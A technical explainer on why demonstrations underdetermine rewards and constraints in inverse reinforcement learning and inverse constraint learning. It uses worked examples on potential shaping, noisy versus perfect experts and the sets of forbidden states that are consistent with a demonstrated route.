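# Why many constraints explain the same behaviour: unidentifiability in inverse reinforcement learning and inverse constraint learning

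## Inferring rewards and constraints from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's goal from its behaviour. The goal is expressed as a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing the agent can do. The behaviour is recorded as demonstrations, which are sequences of states and actions from a human or machine expert. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), sometimes called inverse constraint learning, uses the same kind of record to infer the constraints the expert obeyed while pursuing its reward. Both problems usually have many solutions. For example, a driver who takes the long way round a square may like the view or may be obeying a no-entry sign, and watching her take the same route a hundred times does not show which explanation is right.

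In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) trace the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour to Kalman, who asked in 1964 which functions a control law optimises. They credit Ng and Russell with bringing it into reinforcement learning in 2000. Work on inferring constraints came later and is motivated mostly by safety.

Rules that hold whatever the task tend to be hard to write down. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that must not break the plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. A limit on joint torque is easy to program, but this rule is hard to express mathematically, and the owner may well forget to mention it because any human helper would take it for granted. The problem is worse in driving.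 *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the safe gap between two merging cars depends on speed, traffic and weather, so it can't be set as a single number.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, argue against folding such rules into the reward as penalties, because a self-driving car has to avoid collisions on every trip and a penalty only lowers the reward for having one. A rule like "do not hit people" should still hold when the destination changes, however large the reward for breaking it.

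### From rewards and limits to behaviour

The usual model of an agent that acts step by step is the Markov decision process (MDP). For a delivery robot in an office building, the state could be its position. From the lobby, the robot can cross a wet floor, follow a dry corridor or use the stairs, and each action takes it in one step to the loading bay, where it stays permanently. In general, an action can lead to different next states (a less steady robot might slip), and the model includes the probability of each transition.

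A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, such as always taking the corridor. The reward $r(s,a)$ scores action $a$ in state $s$. It might be 5 for the wet floor, which is quickest, 4 for the corridor, 2 for the stairs and 0 for waiting. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 5 ten steps from now counts for $5 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 1.7$.

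A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function $c(s,a)$, which is never negative, and a budget $b$. The forward problem is to find the best behaviour given all of this:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le b.$$

Suppose the wet floor has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0. A robot that crosses the wet floor with probability $p$ and otherwise takes the corridor has an expected reward of $4+p$ and an expected cost of $p$. The best choice is $p=1$ without a constraint and $p=0.5$ with a cost budget of 0.5.

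Much of the theory replaces the policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that the policy spends on each state-action pair:

$$\mu^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t \, P_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The robot that crosses half the time has an occupancy of 0.05 on the wet floor, 0.05 on the corridor and 0.9 on waiting at the bay. These shares add up to 1. With occupancies as weights, expected reward is a weighted sum, $\sum \mu^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, apart from the constant factor $1-\gamma$, and so is expected cost. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) explains that this turns a problem that is awkward in terms of policies into a linear program. It also limits what behaviour can reveal, because two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected reward under every reward function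 and the same expected cost under every cost function.

### Running the problem backwards

In IRL, the learner is given the environment and the demonstrations and infers the reward $r$. In ICRL, the learner is usually given $r$ as well and infers the constraint. Much depends on the assumption that $r$ is known. Chou and colleagues state the reasoning behind most constraint inference. If the expert did the best it could, any trajectory that earns more reward without breaking a known constraint must break an unknown one. A candidate set of forbidden places must therefore include nowhere the expert visited and at least one place on each of those better trajectories.

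Researchers have built two families of methods on this idea. According to *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026), methods from control theory use the equations that a locally optimal trajectory must satisfy. They need little data but typically require a known model of the dynamics. ICRL methods can handle unknown dynamics, but they often have to explore the environment while learning, and may break the constraint they are trying to find. Better engineering can reduce this practical problem, but the existence of many constraints that explain the same behaviour is a logical problem.

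### Hard and budgeted constraints

A hard constraint is a set of states, or of state-action pairs, that the agent may never visit. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a generic model of a car, with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A speed limit on a particular road rules out every state above 100 km/h, and a particular engine rules out every acceleration above 4 m/s². These constraints look alike in a record of the car's behaviour, although the first is legal and the second is physical.

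If every action in a state is forbidden, any action certain to lead to that state must be forbidden too. Scobee and Sastry add such actions to the forbidden set and repeat until there are none left to add.

A budgeted constraint, often called a soft constraint in the literature, limits the expected discounted sum of a cost, not the cost of any single visit. Yue, Li and Liu (2024) note in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the CMDP covers both kinds of constraint. Since costs are never negative, a budget of zero means that the agent can never visit a pair with positive cost, while a budget above zero gives it some slack. Liu and colleagues explain that the agent may then visit a pair whose cost is far above the budget, as long as it does so rarely enough. With a budget of 0.5, the delivery robot may cross the wet floor on every other trip, which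 may be acceptable for wet floors but is plainly unacceptable for a rule against hitting people.

In practice, many algorithms represent a hard constraint with a classifier whose output lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the inferred cost is never exactly zero. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that users therefore typically set the budget slightly above zero.

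### Perfect and noisy experts

To reason from behaviour to its causes one needs a model of how the expert chooses. The simplest is a perfect optimiser, which always solves the forward problem exactly. People do not. The most common alternative goes back to *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008). In an environment without chance, the noisy expert picks a whole trajectory $\xi$ with probability

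$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z},$$

where $R(\xi)$ is the total reward of the trajectory and $Z$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over all permitted trajectories. The number $\beta$ measures how closely the expert sticks to the reward. As $\beta$ grows the expert becomes a perfect optimiser, and at $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random. With $\beta = 1$ and nothing forbidden, the delivery robot takes the wet floor in 70.5% of runs, the corridor in 26.0% and the stairs in 3.5%. If the wet floor is forbidden, its share passes to the others in proportion, and the corridor rises to 88.1% and the stairs to 11.9%.

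The exponential looks arbitrary, but it follows from a small change to the objective. Entropy regularisation pays the agent a bonus for random choice, measured by the entropy $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ of its choice probabilities. For a single decision between options with rewards $r_i$, the agent maximises

$$\sum_i p_i r_i + \frac{1}{\beta} H(p).$$

The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the maximum the marginal value of each option, $r_i - \frac{1}{\beta}(\ln p_i + 1)$, is the same for all $i$. Solving for $p_i$ gives $p_i \propto e^{\beta r_i}$, the same distribution as the noisy expert's.

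In longer tasks with random transitions, researchers use the causal entropy, which adds up the randomness of the agent's action choices alone, because the agent does not control how the random transitions turn out. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) distinguishes the resulting policy from the similar Boltzmann-rational policy. The Boltzmann-rational agent chooses its current action with some randomness but scores each action as if it would act perfectly from the next step on, whereas the causal-entropy agent takes its own later randomness into account.

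Entropy regularisation makes the optimal policy unique and gives every permitted action some probability. If the corridor were worth 5, the same as the wet floor, a perfect optimiser could mix the two in any proportion, but an entropy-regularised one would choose them equally often. Because every permitted action has some probability, an action that never appears in a very long record is probably forbidden. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that uniqueness holds for any strictly convex regulariser, but with some of these, such as the sparse Tsallis entropy, a permitted action can have zero probability. Inferring that an unobserved action is forbidden therefore depends on a particular assumption about how experts err. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) show more generally in *Reward Compatibility* that different assumptions about how an expert's policy relates to the reward lead to different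 estimates of that reward from the same policy.

### What it means to identify a constraint

A reward or constraint is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. It is partially identifiable if such data would only narrow it down to a known set of alternatives.

Suppose the delivery robot is a perfect optimiser, its rewards are known, and it always takes the corridor. Then the corridor must be allowed, and the wet floor, which has a higher reward, must be forbidden. The stairs could be either. They have a lower reward than the corridor, so the robot would avoid them even if they were allowed, and observing more deliveries would not show whether they are. Kim and colleagues describe the general problem that the data cannot distinguish between two constraints that differ only on states the expert never visits.

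A noisy robot with $\beta = 1$ would take the stairs in 11.9% of runs if they were allowed, so a long enough record shows whether they are. The environment and the true constraint are the same as before, and only the assumption about the expert has changed.

Two further terms describe the alternatives. An equivalence class is a set of rewards, or of constraints, that produce the same behaviour in a given environment. Skalse and colleagues define it through a function $f$ that turns a reward into whatever the learner can observe, so that $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent exactly when $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$. The feasible set contains every reward, cost or forbidden set under which the observed expert is optimal. Lazzati and colleagues write it for rewards as

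$$\{\, r : J^{\pi_E}(r) = J^*(r) \,\},$$

where $J^{\pi_E}(r)$ is what the expert's policy earns under $r$ and $J^*(r)$ is the most that any policy could earn.

The feasible set and the equivalence class differ when the optimal policy is not unique. A reward that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it belongs to the feasible set of every perfect optimiser, even though an agent with this reward might do anything. With entropy regularisation, the optimal policy is unique and the feasible set is exactly one equivalence class.

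Definitions of the feasible set also differ in inverse constraint learning. Yue and colleagues admit only costs that mark as few state-action pairs as possible as violations, so the stairs are allowed. The expert's behaviour provides no evidence for preferring a smaller set of violations, so this preference comes from the definition.

Skalse and colleagues observe that it does no harm for many rewards to explain the same behaviour if they all lead to the same result in the intended use. A robot that will only repeat this delivery with these rewards needs no information about the stairs, but it would need that information if the corridor were blocked.

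The results so far assume unlimited data, but real records are short. Ten deliveries without the stairs don't show that the noisy robot is forbidden to use them, because a robot free to use them would still have a 28% chance of avoiding them every time. Over fifty deliveries, that chance falls to about 0.2%. This is sampling error, which shrinks with more demonstrations. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) separates sampling error from unidentifiability by defining one feasible set for the expert's true policy and another for the policy estimated from data, then examining how close they are. Yue and colleagues bound the corresponding error for costs by the errors in the estimated dynamics and the estimated expert policy, so it vanishes as those estimates improve. The estimate then converges to the feasible set, which may still contain many constraints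 besides the true one.

### A route graph

A slightly larger example shows most of the difficulties. A traveller goes from a start S to a goal G along one-way edges, passing through some of the junctions x, y, z, d and w. The edges S→x, x→y, z→y and y→G each cost 1, and S→z costs 2. Two other routes avoid y.

| Route | Total cost |
|---|---|
| S–x–y–G | 3 |
| S–z–y–G | 4 |
| S–d–G | 5 |
| S–w–G | 7 |

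The reward of a route is minus its total travel cost, without discounting. These travel costs are part of the reward and are separate from the cost function $c$ of a constraint.

The expert takes S–d–G at a cost of 5, although routes costing 3 and 4 exist. A noisy traveller might do this by accident. With $\beta = 1$ and nothing forbidden, it would take S–d–G in about 9% of runs, but three times in a row in only about 0.07%. A perfect optimiser would never take it by accident, so one trip is enough to infer that S–d–G is allowed and that something blocks each of the two lower-cost routes. Further identical trips add no information. They don't show where those routes are blocked, or whether S–w–G is blocked too.

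## Why behaviour does not fix the reward

If we know the traveller's travel costs, we can infer that it is avoiding something when it takes S–d–G over two cheaper routes. Someone who did not know the costs could just as well conclude that nothing is forbidden and the traveller likes junction d. Even without constraints, many rewards lead to the same behaviour, and how many depends on whether the expert is perfect or noisy.

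### Rewards that make any behaviour optimal

Any constant reward, such as the zero reward, makes every policy optimal, so a perfect expert's feasible set always contains useless rewards. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) calls this problem degeneracy and treats it as a key issue for all three of its algorithms.

They also worked out the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Suppose the reward $R(s)$ depends only on the state, and number the actions so that the expert's action is $a_1$ in every state. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, with one row for each current state. The value $V(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from state $s$ onwards. Under the expert's policy, $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1}V$, so $V = (I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$.

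The expert collects $R(s)$ in state $s$ whatever it does there, so an action matters only through the states it leads to. As Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derive from Bellman's optimality condition, the policy is optimal exactly when $P_{a_1}V \ge P_aV$ in every state and for every action $a$. Substituting for $V$ gives

$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0 .$$

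At each step, a robot chooses whether to be in room A or room B next. The discount factor is 0.5, and the robot always chooses B. This behaviour is optimal whenever $R(B) \ge R(A)$. The reward pairs $(R(A), R(B))$ that satisfy this condition fill half of the plane of possible rewards, and include (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1000) and (−5, −4).

To choose among the possible rewards, Ng and Russell use a linear program to find the one that separates the observed policy most clearly from the alternatives. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this gives −1 for room A and 1 for room B. The choice is convenient, but the robot would behave the same way if room B's reward were only slightly higher than room A's.

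Rewards that also depend on the action allow another trivial explanation. If the reward is 1 for taking the expert's action in each state and 0 for any other action, the expert is optimal by construction. The reward for matching the expert can differ between states, but only within limits, because a very large reward in one state could draw the agent away from the expert's action in another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow any positive values, which is too permissive.

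### Potential shaping

It would be easy to throw out the constant rewards by hand. A harder problem is that any sensible reward has a whole family of equally sensible relatives. Let $\eta$ be any function that gives each state a number, called its potential. Potential shaping replaces the reward $r$ by

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \eta(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\eta(s')],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The agent receives the potential of the state it is in and pays back the discounted potential of the state it enters. Along a trajectory of $T$ steps, nearly everything cancels:

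$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\eta(s_t)-\gamma\,\eta(s_{t+1})\big] = \eta(s_0)-\gamma^T\eta(s_T).$$

The last term shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, leaving only $\eta(s_0)$. The agent cannot change where it starts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies does not change.

In the two-room robot, let the reward now depend on the move, and choose $\eta(A)=4$ and $\eta(B)=0$.

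| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to A | 1 | 1 + 4 − 2 = 3 |
| A to B | 0 | 0 + 4 − 0 = 4 |
| B to A | 0 | 0 + 0 − 2 = −2 |
| B to B | 3 | 3 + 0 − 0 = 3 |

Starting in A, a robot that stays there for ever earns 2 under the original reward and 6 under the shaped one. A robot that goes to B and stays there earns 3 and 7. Both totals rise by 4, so going to B is still better by 1. Totals for a robot starting in B are the same under both rewards. Yet a reader of the table would describe a robot with the original reward quite differently from one with the shaped reward, because in room A the original reward is higher for staying and the shaped reward is higher for leaving.

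The idea came from work on designing rewards rather than inferring them. Designers often add extra rewards during training to guide a learning agent, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which additions leave the optimal policy unchanged. They proved that potential shaping always does, and that any other addition can lead to a suboptimal policy unless one assumes more about the environment. They traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to these other additions. For example, an agent that earns a bonus for each step towards a goal and loses nothing for steps away from it can collect bonuses by walking in circles. With potential shaping, it would lose those bonuses on the steps away from the goal.

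This freedom is useful to a designer, but it also means that an observer cannot use any record of optimal behaviour to tell the two columns of the table apart.

### What a noisy expert adds

Entropy regularisation rules out the constant explanations of purposeful behaviour, because an agent with a constant reward would choose at random. It does not rule out potential shaping. Write $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ for the value of taking action $a$ first, where $V$ now includes the bonus for randomness. With the noise parameter $\beta$ from the noisy expert's formula, the optimal policy is

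$$\pi(a\mid s) = e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}, \qquad V(s)=\tfrac1\beta\ln\sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

$$r(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\ln \pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

An unlimited record determines $\pi$ and the transition probabilities, but not $V$. Cao and colleagues prove that any function $v$ of the state can take the place of $V$, and that each choice gives exactly one reward under which the observed policy is optimal. Substituting that reward and $v$ into the formula for $V(s)$ turns the exponent into $\ln\pi(a\mid s)+\beta v(s)$. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the formula then returns $v(s)$. The rest of their proof shows that no other function solves the equation.

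Two rewards with the same noisy policy therefore differ only by a potential shaping term, $\eta(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\eta(s')]$, where $\eta$ is the difference between their values. The policy determines everything else about the reward. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward has $nk$ entries. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. This leaves $n$ free, one potential for each state.

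With $\beta=1$, under either column of the table, the two-room robot stays put 44.7% of the time when it is in A and 98.5% of the time when it is in B. The reward has four entries but the policy gives only two numbers, so the potentials $\eta(A)$ and $\eta(B)$ are left free. Adding the same constant to all four entries is the special case where $\eta(A)=\eta(B)$.

Doubling all four entries does change the behaviour, because it makes the robot less random. The behaviour therefore fixes the reward's scale, but only because the learner is given $\beta$. The policy depends on the product of $\beta$ and the reward, so a robot that follows a weak preference carefully looks the same as one that follows a strong preference carelessly.

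Setting $v=0$ gives one member of the class, which is the logarithm of the policy divided by $\beta$. Its entries, in the order of the table, are −0.80, −0.59, −4.23 and −0.01. Every state then has value zero, so an agent with this reward has no reason to look ahead. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) calls it the myopic reward. It is easy to compute, but it only restates what the expert does. The paper shows that restricting a standard form of IRL to such rewards makes it equivalent to fitting the policy directly by maximum likelihood, with no model of the environment.

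*Statistical Analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to select another representative of the class. This makes the statistical problem well posed, with a definite reward to estimate and an error to bound, but the expert may have had any other reward in the class.

The ambiguity also depends on which variables the reward can depend on. Skalse and colleagues let it depend on the next state $s'$ as well as on $s$ and $a$, and find that this gives the reward another way to change without changing behaviour. If an action leads to a dry or a wet floor with equal chance, rewards of 2 and 0 for the two outcomes have the same average as rewards of 1 and 1. The agent chooses before it knows the outcome, so only the average affects its behaviour. Skalse and colleagues also prove that the Boltzmann-rational expert, who expects to act perfectly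 from the next step on, leaves exactly the same ambiguity as the causal-entropy expert.

These results hold for a single environment without constraints. When a constraint is active, meaning the expert meets it with equality, more rewards explain the same behaviour. Observing behaviour under the same reward in a second, sufficiently different environment can determine the reward up to an unknown constant.

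### A perfect expert gives only inequalities

Any reward under which a perfect expert is optimal has the form

$$r(s,a) = v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]-g(s,a), \qquad g(s,a)\ge 0,$$

where $v$ is the optimal value and $g$ is what the agent loses by taking action $a$ and acting perfectly afterwards. The loss is zero for the actions the expert takes. For a noisy expert, the term $\frac1\beta\ln\pi(a\mid s)$ stands in the place of $-g(s,a)$, so the frequency of each mistake gives its size. A perfect expert makes no mistakes, and the record shows only that the losses are not negative.

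Under the original reward, the two-room robot loses 0.5 by staying in A for one more step and 4.5 by leaving B for a step. A perfect robot would behave the same way if these losses were 0.001 and 1000. There are now $n$ free potentials and $n(k-1)$ free losses, which together match the number of entries in the reward. The inequalities rule out some rewards but do not reduce the dimension of the space of rewards.

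Potential shaping accounts for only some of the reward changes that are consistent with a perfect expert's behaviour. Cao and colleagues point out that the 1999 result concerns changes that preserve the optimal policy in every environment. In one fixed environment, many other changes preserve it too.

How the expert breaks ties also matters. If it takes every optimal action some of the time, an action it never takes must have a loss above zero. Any such action therefore rules out the zero reward. Skalse and colleagues use this stronger assumption to describe the class exactly. An expert that always picks the same action from several equally good ones gives no such evidence.

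Rewards in states the expert never visits are even less constrained, though they still have limits. Suppose nothing is forbidden in the route graph and the traveller takes S–x–y–G at a cost of 3. The edge from d to G could carry a reward of 100 if the edge from S to d costs at least 103. Skalse and colleagues describe the general case, in which rewards in unvisited states can vary at will as long as the steps leading out of the visited region compensate for them.

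### Continuous spaces, deadlines and other discounting

The counting argument works only for finite sets of states and actions, but a steering angle or a joint position can take infinitely many values. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the theorem to general state and action spaces for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Two rewards give an entropy-regularised expert the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by potential shaping plus an arbitrary change on state-action pairs that the expert reaches with probability zero.

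Some of these pairs are harmless. A car that chooses from a continuous range of angles has no chance of picking exactly 10 degrees, so the reward at that one angle can be anything without changing the car's behaviour. Other pairs matter more, such as two rewards that differ only in a part of the building that the robot cannot reach from its starting point. Noise does not help tell these rewards apart, because the robot cannot reach that part of the building under any reward.

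State-action pairs with a small positive probability are identifiable in theory, but learning about them takes many observations. The two-room robot leaves B in only 1.5% of its choices there, so there is a 23% chance that 100 visits to B include no departure.

Their proof also shows how to recognise a change of reward that behaviour cannot reveal. If the added part were the agent's only reward, every action the expert might take would be equally good. In the table, the added parts are 2, 4, −2 and 0. A robot that received only these would earn 4 starting from A and 0 starting from B, whatever it did.

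The same test applies when the learner assumes a simpler form for the reward. If the two-room reward depended only on the current room, a shaping term could not vary with the next room, so $\eta(A)$ and $\eta(B)$ would have to be equal, and the reward would be known up to a constant. But a robot with such a reward would choose B equally often from either room, and this one chooses it 55.3% of the time from A and 98.5% from B. The learner could therefore tell from the record that the assumption is false, although a false assumption may not always be detectable this way.

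Deadlines can remove the ambiguity without any assumption of this kind. Over a finite number of steps, the telescoping sum leaves the term $-\gamma^T\eta(s_T)$, which depends on the final state, and the agent can influence that state. Suppose the two-room robot has one step left and gets nothing afterwards. In room A it stays with probability 73% under the original reward and 27% under the shaped one, although the two rewards produce the same behaviour over an endless task. One step earlier, its choices also show which room it prefers to be in at the end, and by how much.

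Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour before a known deadline can identify the reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same over time, the value of each final state is known, and the agent's possible paths are varied enough. A robot that must alternate between two rooms fails the last condition. Adding $c$ to every reward in one room and subtracting $c/\gamma$ in the other does not change its choices. If the reward may change from step to step, the full ambiguity returns.

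The telescoping also depends on how the expert discounts. Most work on IRL assumes exponential discounting, where each further step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite extensive evidence from the behavioural sciences that hyperbolic discounting fits people better. A hyperbolic discounter might give a reward $t$ steps away the weight $d(t)=1/(1+t)$. A shaping term then adds

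$$\eta(s_0)+\sum_{t\ge1}\big[d(t)-\gamma\,d(t-1)\big]\,\eta(s_t)$$

to the total. With exponential weights every bracket is zero. With hyperbolic weights and $\gamma=0.5$, the bracket is zero for $t=1$ but $1/3-1/4=1/12$ for $t=2$. A plan gains a twelfth of the potential of whatever state it reaches after two steps, and a large enough potential can change which plan looks best. No other value of $\gamma$ makes all the brackets vanish, because the ratio between successive weights keeps changing.

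Ordinary potential shaping can therefore alter the behaviour of a hyperbolic discounter, but its reward is still not identifiable. If the agent replans in the same way at every step, its policy still provides only $n(k-1)$ numbers for $nk$ unknowns. The set of indistinguishable rewards is not the same as under exponential discounting, so a learner that assumes exponential discounting may infer a set that excludes the true reward.

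### When the ambiguity matters

The function $f$ turns a reward into the learner's data. Two rewards are equivalent if $f$ gives the same data for both, and Skalse and colleagues call the resulting division of all rewards into equivalence classes the invariance partition of $f$. Anything the learner computes from the data is the same for every reward in a class, so no later processing can tell those rewards apart.

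The intended use has a partition too. Let $g$ turn a reward into whatever the user finally wants, such as an optimal policy for the same environment. The data are sufficient if

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1)=g(R_2),$$

so that any reward that fits the data gives the right answer.

For the two-room robot, a noisy record is enough to find the optimal policy. The original, shaped and myopic rewards all send the robot to B. A perfect robot's record would not be enough to predict how a noisy robot behaves, because it does not show how large the losses are. Neither record shows which room the robot would prefer to start in. The best policy earns 3 from A and 6 from B under the original reward, but 7 from A and 6 from B under the shaped reward, so the preferred starting room changes from B to A.

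Finding an optimal policy in the same environment requires so little information about the reward that nearly every source of data Skalse and colleagues examine is sufficient. The exception is error-free comparisons, in which a person always ranks pairs of trajectories correctly. Suppose the person ranks trajectory X above Y and Y above Z. Their rewards might be 3, 1 and 0, or 3, 2 and 0. An action that leads to X or Z with equal chance has an expected reward of 1.5, which is better than a certain Y if Y is worth 1 and worse if Y is worth 2. If the person makes mistakes in the way the noisy-choice formula describes, the comparisons do show how far apart the rewards are, because the person makes more errors when the rewards are close.

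Skalse and Abate distinguish between learning a reward to imitate an expert and learning one to understand the expert. A reward used for imitation need not match the expert's intentions as long as it helps reproduce the behaviour, but it must match them if it is meant to describe what the expert wants. Reward shaping alone can change which situations the expert appears to prefer.

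## Which forbidden sets fit the same demonstrations

Knowing the reward removes the ambiguity caused by potential shaping, but the constraint can still be ambiguous. If the expert is a perfect optimiser and the constraint is hard, meaning that it forbids a set $F$ of states, many different sets $F$ can make the same demonstration optimal.

### Two tests for a forbidden set

Let $\xi_E$ be the demonstrated trajectory and $R(\xi)$ the total reward of a trajectory $\xi$, and assume for now that every action has a certain outcome. A forbidden set explains the demonstration if it passes two tests. It must contain no state that the expert visited, and at least one state on every trajectory that earns more:

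$$\xi_E \cap F = \varnothing, \qquad\quad \xi \cap F \ne \varnothing \;\text{ whenever }\; R(\xi) > R(\xi_E).$$

Only trajectories that respect the known constraints count here, such as the dynamics, the start and the goal.

The feasible set contains exactly the forbidden sets that pass both tests, since those are the sets that make the expert optimal. A trajectory that ties with the demonstration places no condition on $F$, because a perfect optimiser could have picked either.

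When actions have random outcomes, the same reasoning applies to policies. $F$ must contain no state the expert might reach, and every better policy must have some chance of entering $F$. With several demonstrations, perhaps of different tasks under one shared rule, $F$ must meet both conditions for each one.

In the route graph, the traveller visits S, d and G, so $F$ can contain only x, y, z and w. These four junctions have 16 subsets. The demonstration has a cost of 5, and two routes have lower costs, S–x–y–G at 3 and S–z–y–G at 4. To block both, $F$ must contain either y or both x and z. Eight subsets contain y, and two more contain x and z but not y, one with w and one without, so ten sets fit.

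| Sets that leave S–d–G and S–w–G open | Sets that leave only S–d–G open |
|---|---|
| {y} | {y, w} |
| {x, z} | {x, z, w} |
| {x, y} | {x, y, w} |
| {y, z} | {y, z, w} |
| {x, y, z} | {x, y, z, w} |

If the rule could also close single edges, there would be even more explanations. For example, closing only the edge from y to G would explain the demonstrations.

### One largest set and several smallest ones

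Adding an unvisited state to a consistent set never makes it inconsistent. The expert did not go there, so the first test still holds, and forbidding the extra state can only block more of the better routes. The largest consistent set is therefore always the set of all states the expert did not visit. In the route graph this is {x, y, z, w}. In an office building with a thousand rooms, it would forbid every room that the delivery robot did not enter.

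There can be several smallest sets, meaning sets that would no longer fit the demonstrations if any state were removed. Here they are {y} and {x, z}. The second has more members, but removing x would open S–x–y–G and removing z would open S–z–y–G. The number of smallest sets can grow quickly. If three better routes share no junctions and each passes through four unvisited junctions, blocking one on each route gives $4^3 = 64$ smallest sets.

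No better route uses w, so the demonstration provides no evidence about it. It belongs to five of the ten sets, the same share as with no demonstration. By contrast, y belongs to eight, and x and z to six each. Reading these shares as probabilities, such as 80% for y, requires treating all ten sets as equally likely, which the demonstration does not support. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, suggest estimating such a distribution by drawing random constraints from the feasible set. Choosing a set by likelihood or by size also requires assumptions beyond the demonstration.

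The sets in each column of the table leave exactly the same routes open. Junctions x and z lead only to y, so if y is forbidden, a traveller at either one is stuck. Forbidding x and z as well changes nothing for a trip from S to G. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. The backward reachable tube is the set of states from which the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding a violation, whatever it does. Forbidding the whole tube gives the same optimal policies as forbidding only the violation.

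A car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop. If it is 20 m from a wall on a road too narrow to turn, it will hit the wall. A careful driver never gets into that situation, so her demonstrations look the same whether the rule forbids hitting the wall or forbids being 20 m from it at that speed.

If the expert's choices are noisy, a long record of trips shows whether S–w–G is open, as with the delivery robot's stairs, and so which column of the table contains the true set. But every set in a column gives the same probabilities for complete routes, so no number of trips from S to G can tell those sets apart.

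Qadri and colleagues also prove that, for a noisy expert, an exact version of a common ICRL method returns the whole tube. If the true forbidden set is {y}, the method would return {x, y, z}, because a traveller without constraints sometimes visits each of the three and the expert never visits any of them. In simulations, they trained the method on about 200 demonstrations of a car avoiding a round obstacle. The learned sets resembled the tubes they had computed separately, and the tube was larger for a less manoeuvrable car.

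### The integer program

Chou and colleagues turned the two tests into a problem that a computer can solve. They divide the space into $N$ cells and give each cell a variable $o_i$, which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. Let $D_j$ be the cells on demonstration $j$ and $U_k$ the cells on the better trajectory $k$. The problem is to find

$$o_1,\dots,o_N \in \{0,1\} \quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_{i\in D_j} o_i = 0 \;\text{ for all } j, \qquad \sum_{i\in U_k} o_i \ge 1 \;\text{ for all } k.$$

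For the route graph, the first condition sets the variables of S, d and G to 0, and the second becomes $o_x+o_y\ge1$ and $o_z+o_y\ge1$. This is an integer feasibility problem, so any of the ten sets is an acceptable answer.

In this plain form, finding a forbidden set that fits the demonstrations is easy, because if any set fits, forbidding every unvisited cell also fits. Finding the smallest such set is much harder in general. An integer solver is useful for that, or when the learner adds prior knowledge about the obstacle's shape.

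The cells can also be ranges of a feature such as slope. Chou and colleagues simulated a robot that slips on steep ground, divided the possible slopes into steps of 0.005, and recovered the true limit of 0.05 from a single demonstration. Each observation gives information about every place with the same slope, but the learner must be given slope as the relevant feature in advance.

### Finding the better trajectories

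Listing the better routes is easy in a small graph, but a robot arm can move in infinitely many ways. Chou and colleagues sample better trajectories with a method called hit-and-run. It treats a whole trajectory as one point in a space that has a coordinate for each state variable and control at each time step. The method works as follows:

1. Start at a trajectory that costs less than the demonstration and satisfies the known constraints.
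2. Pick a random direction and find how far one can move in it before the trajectory becomes too costly or breaks a known constraint.
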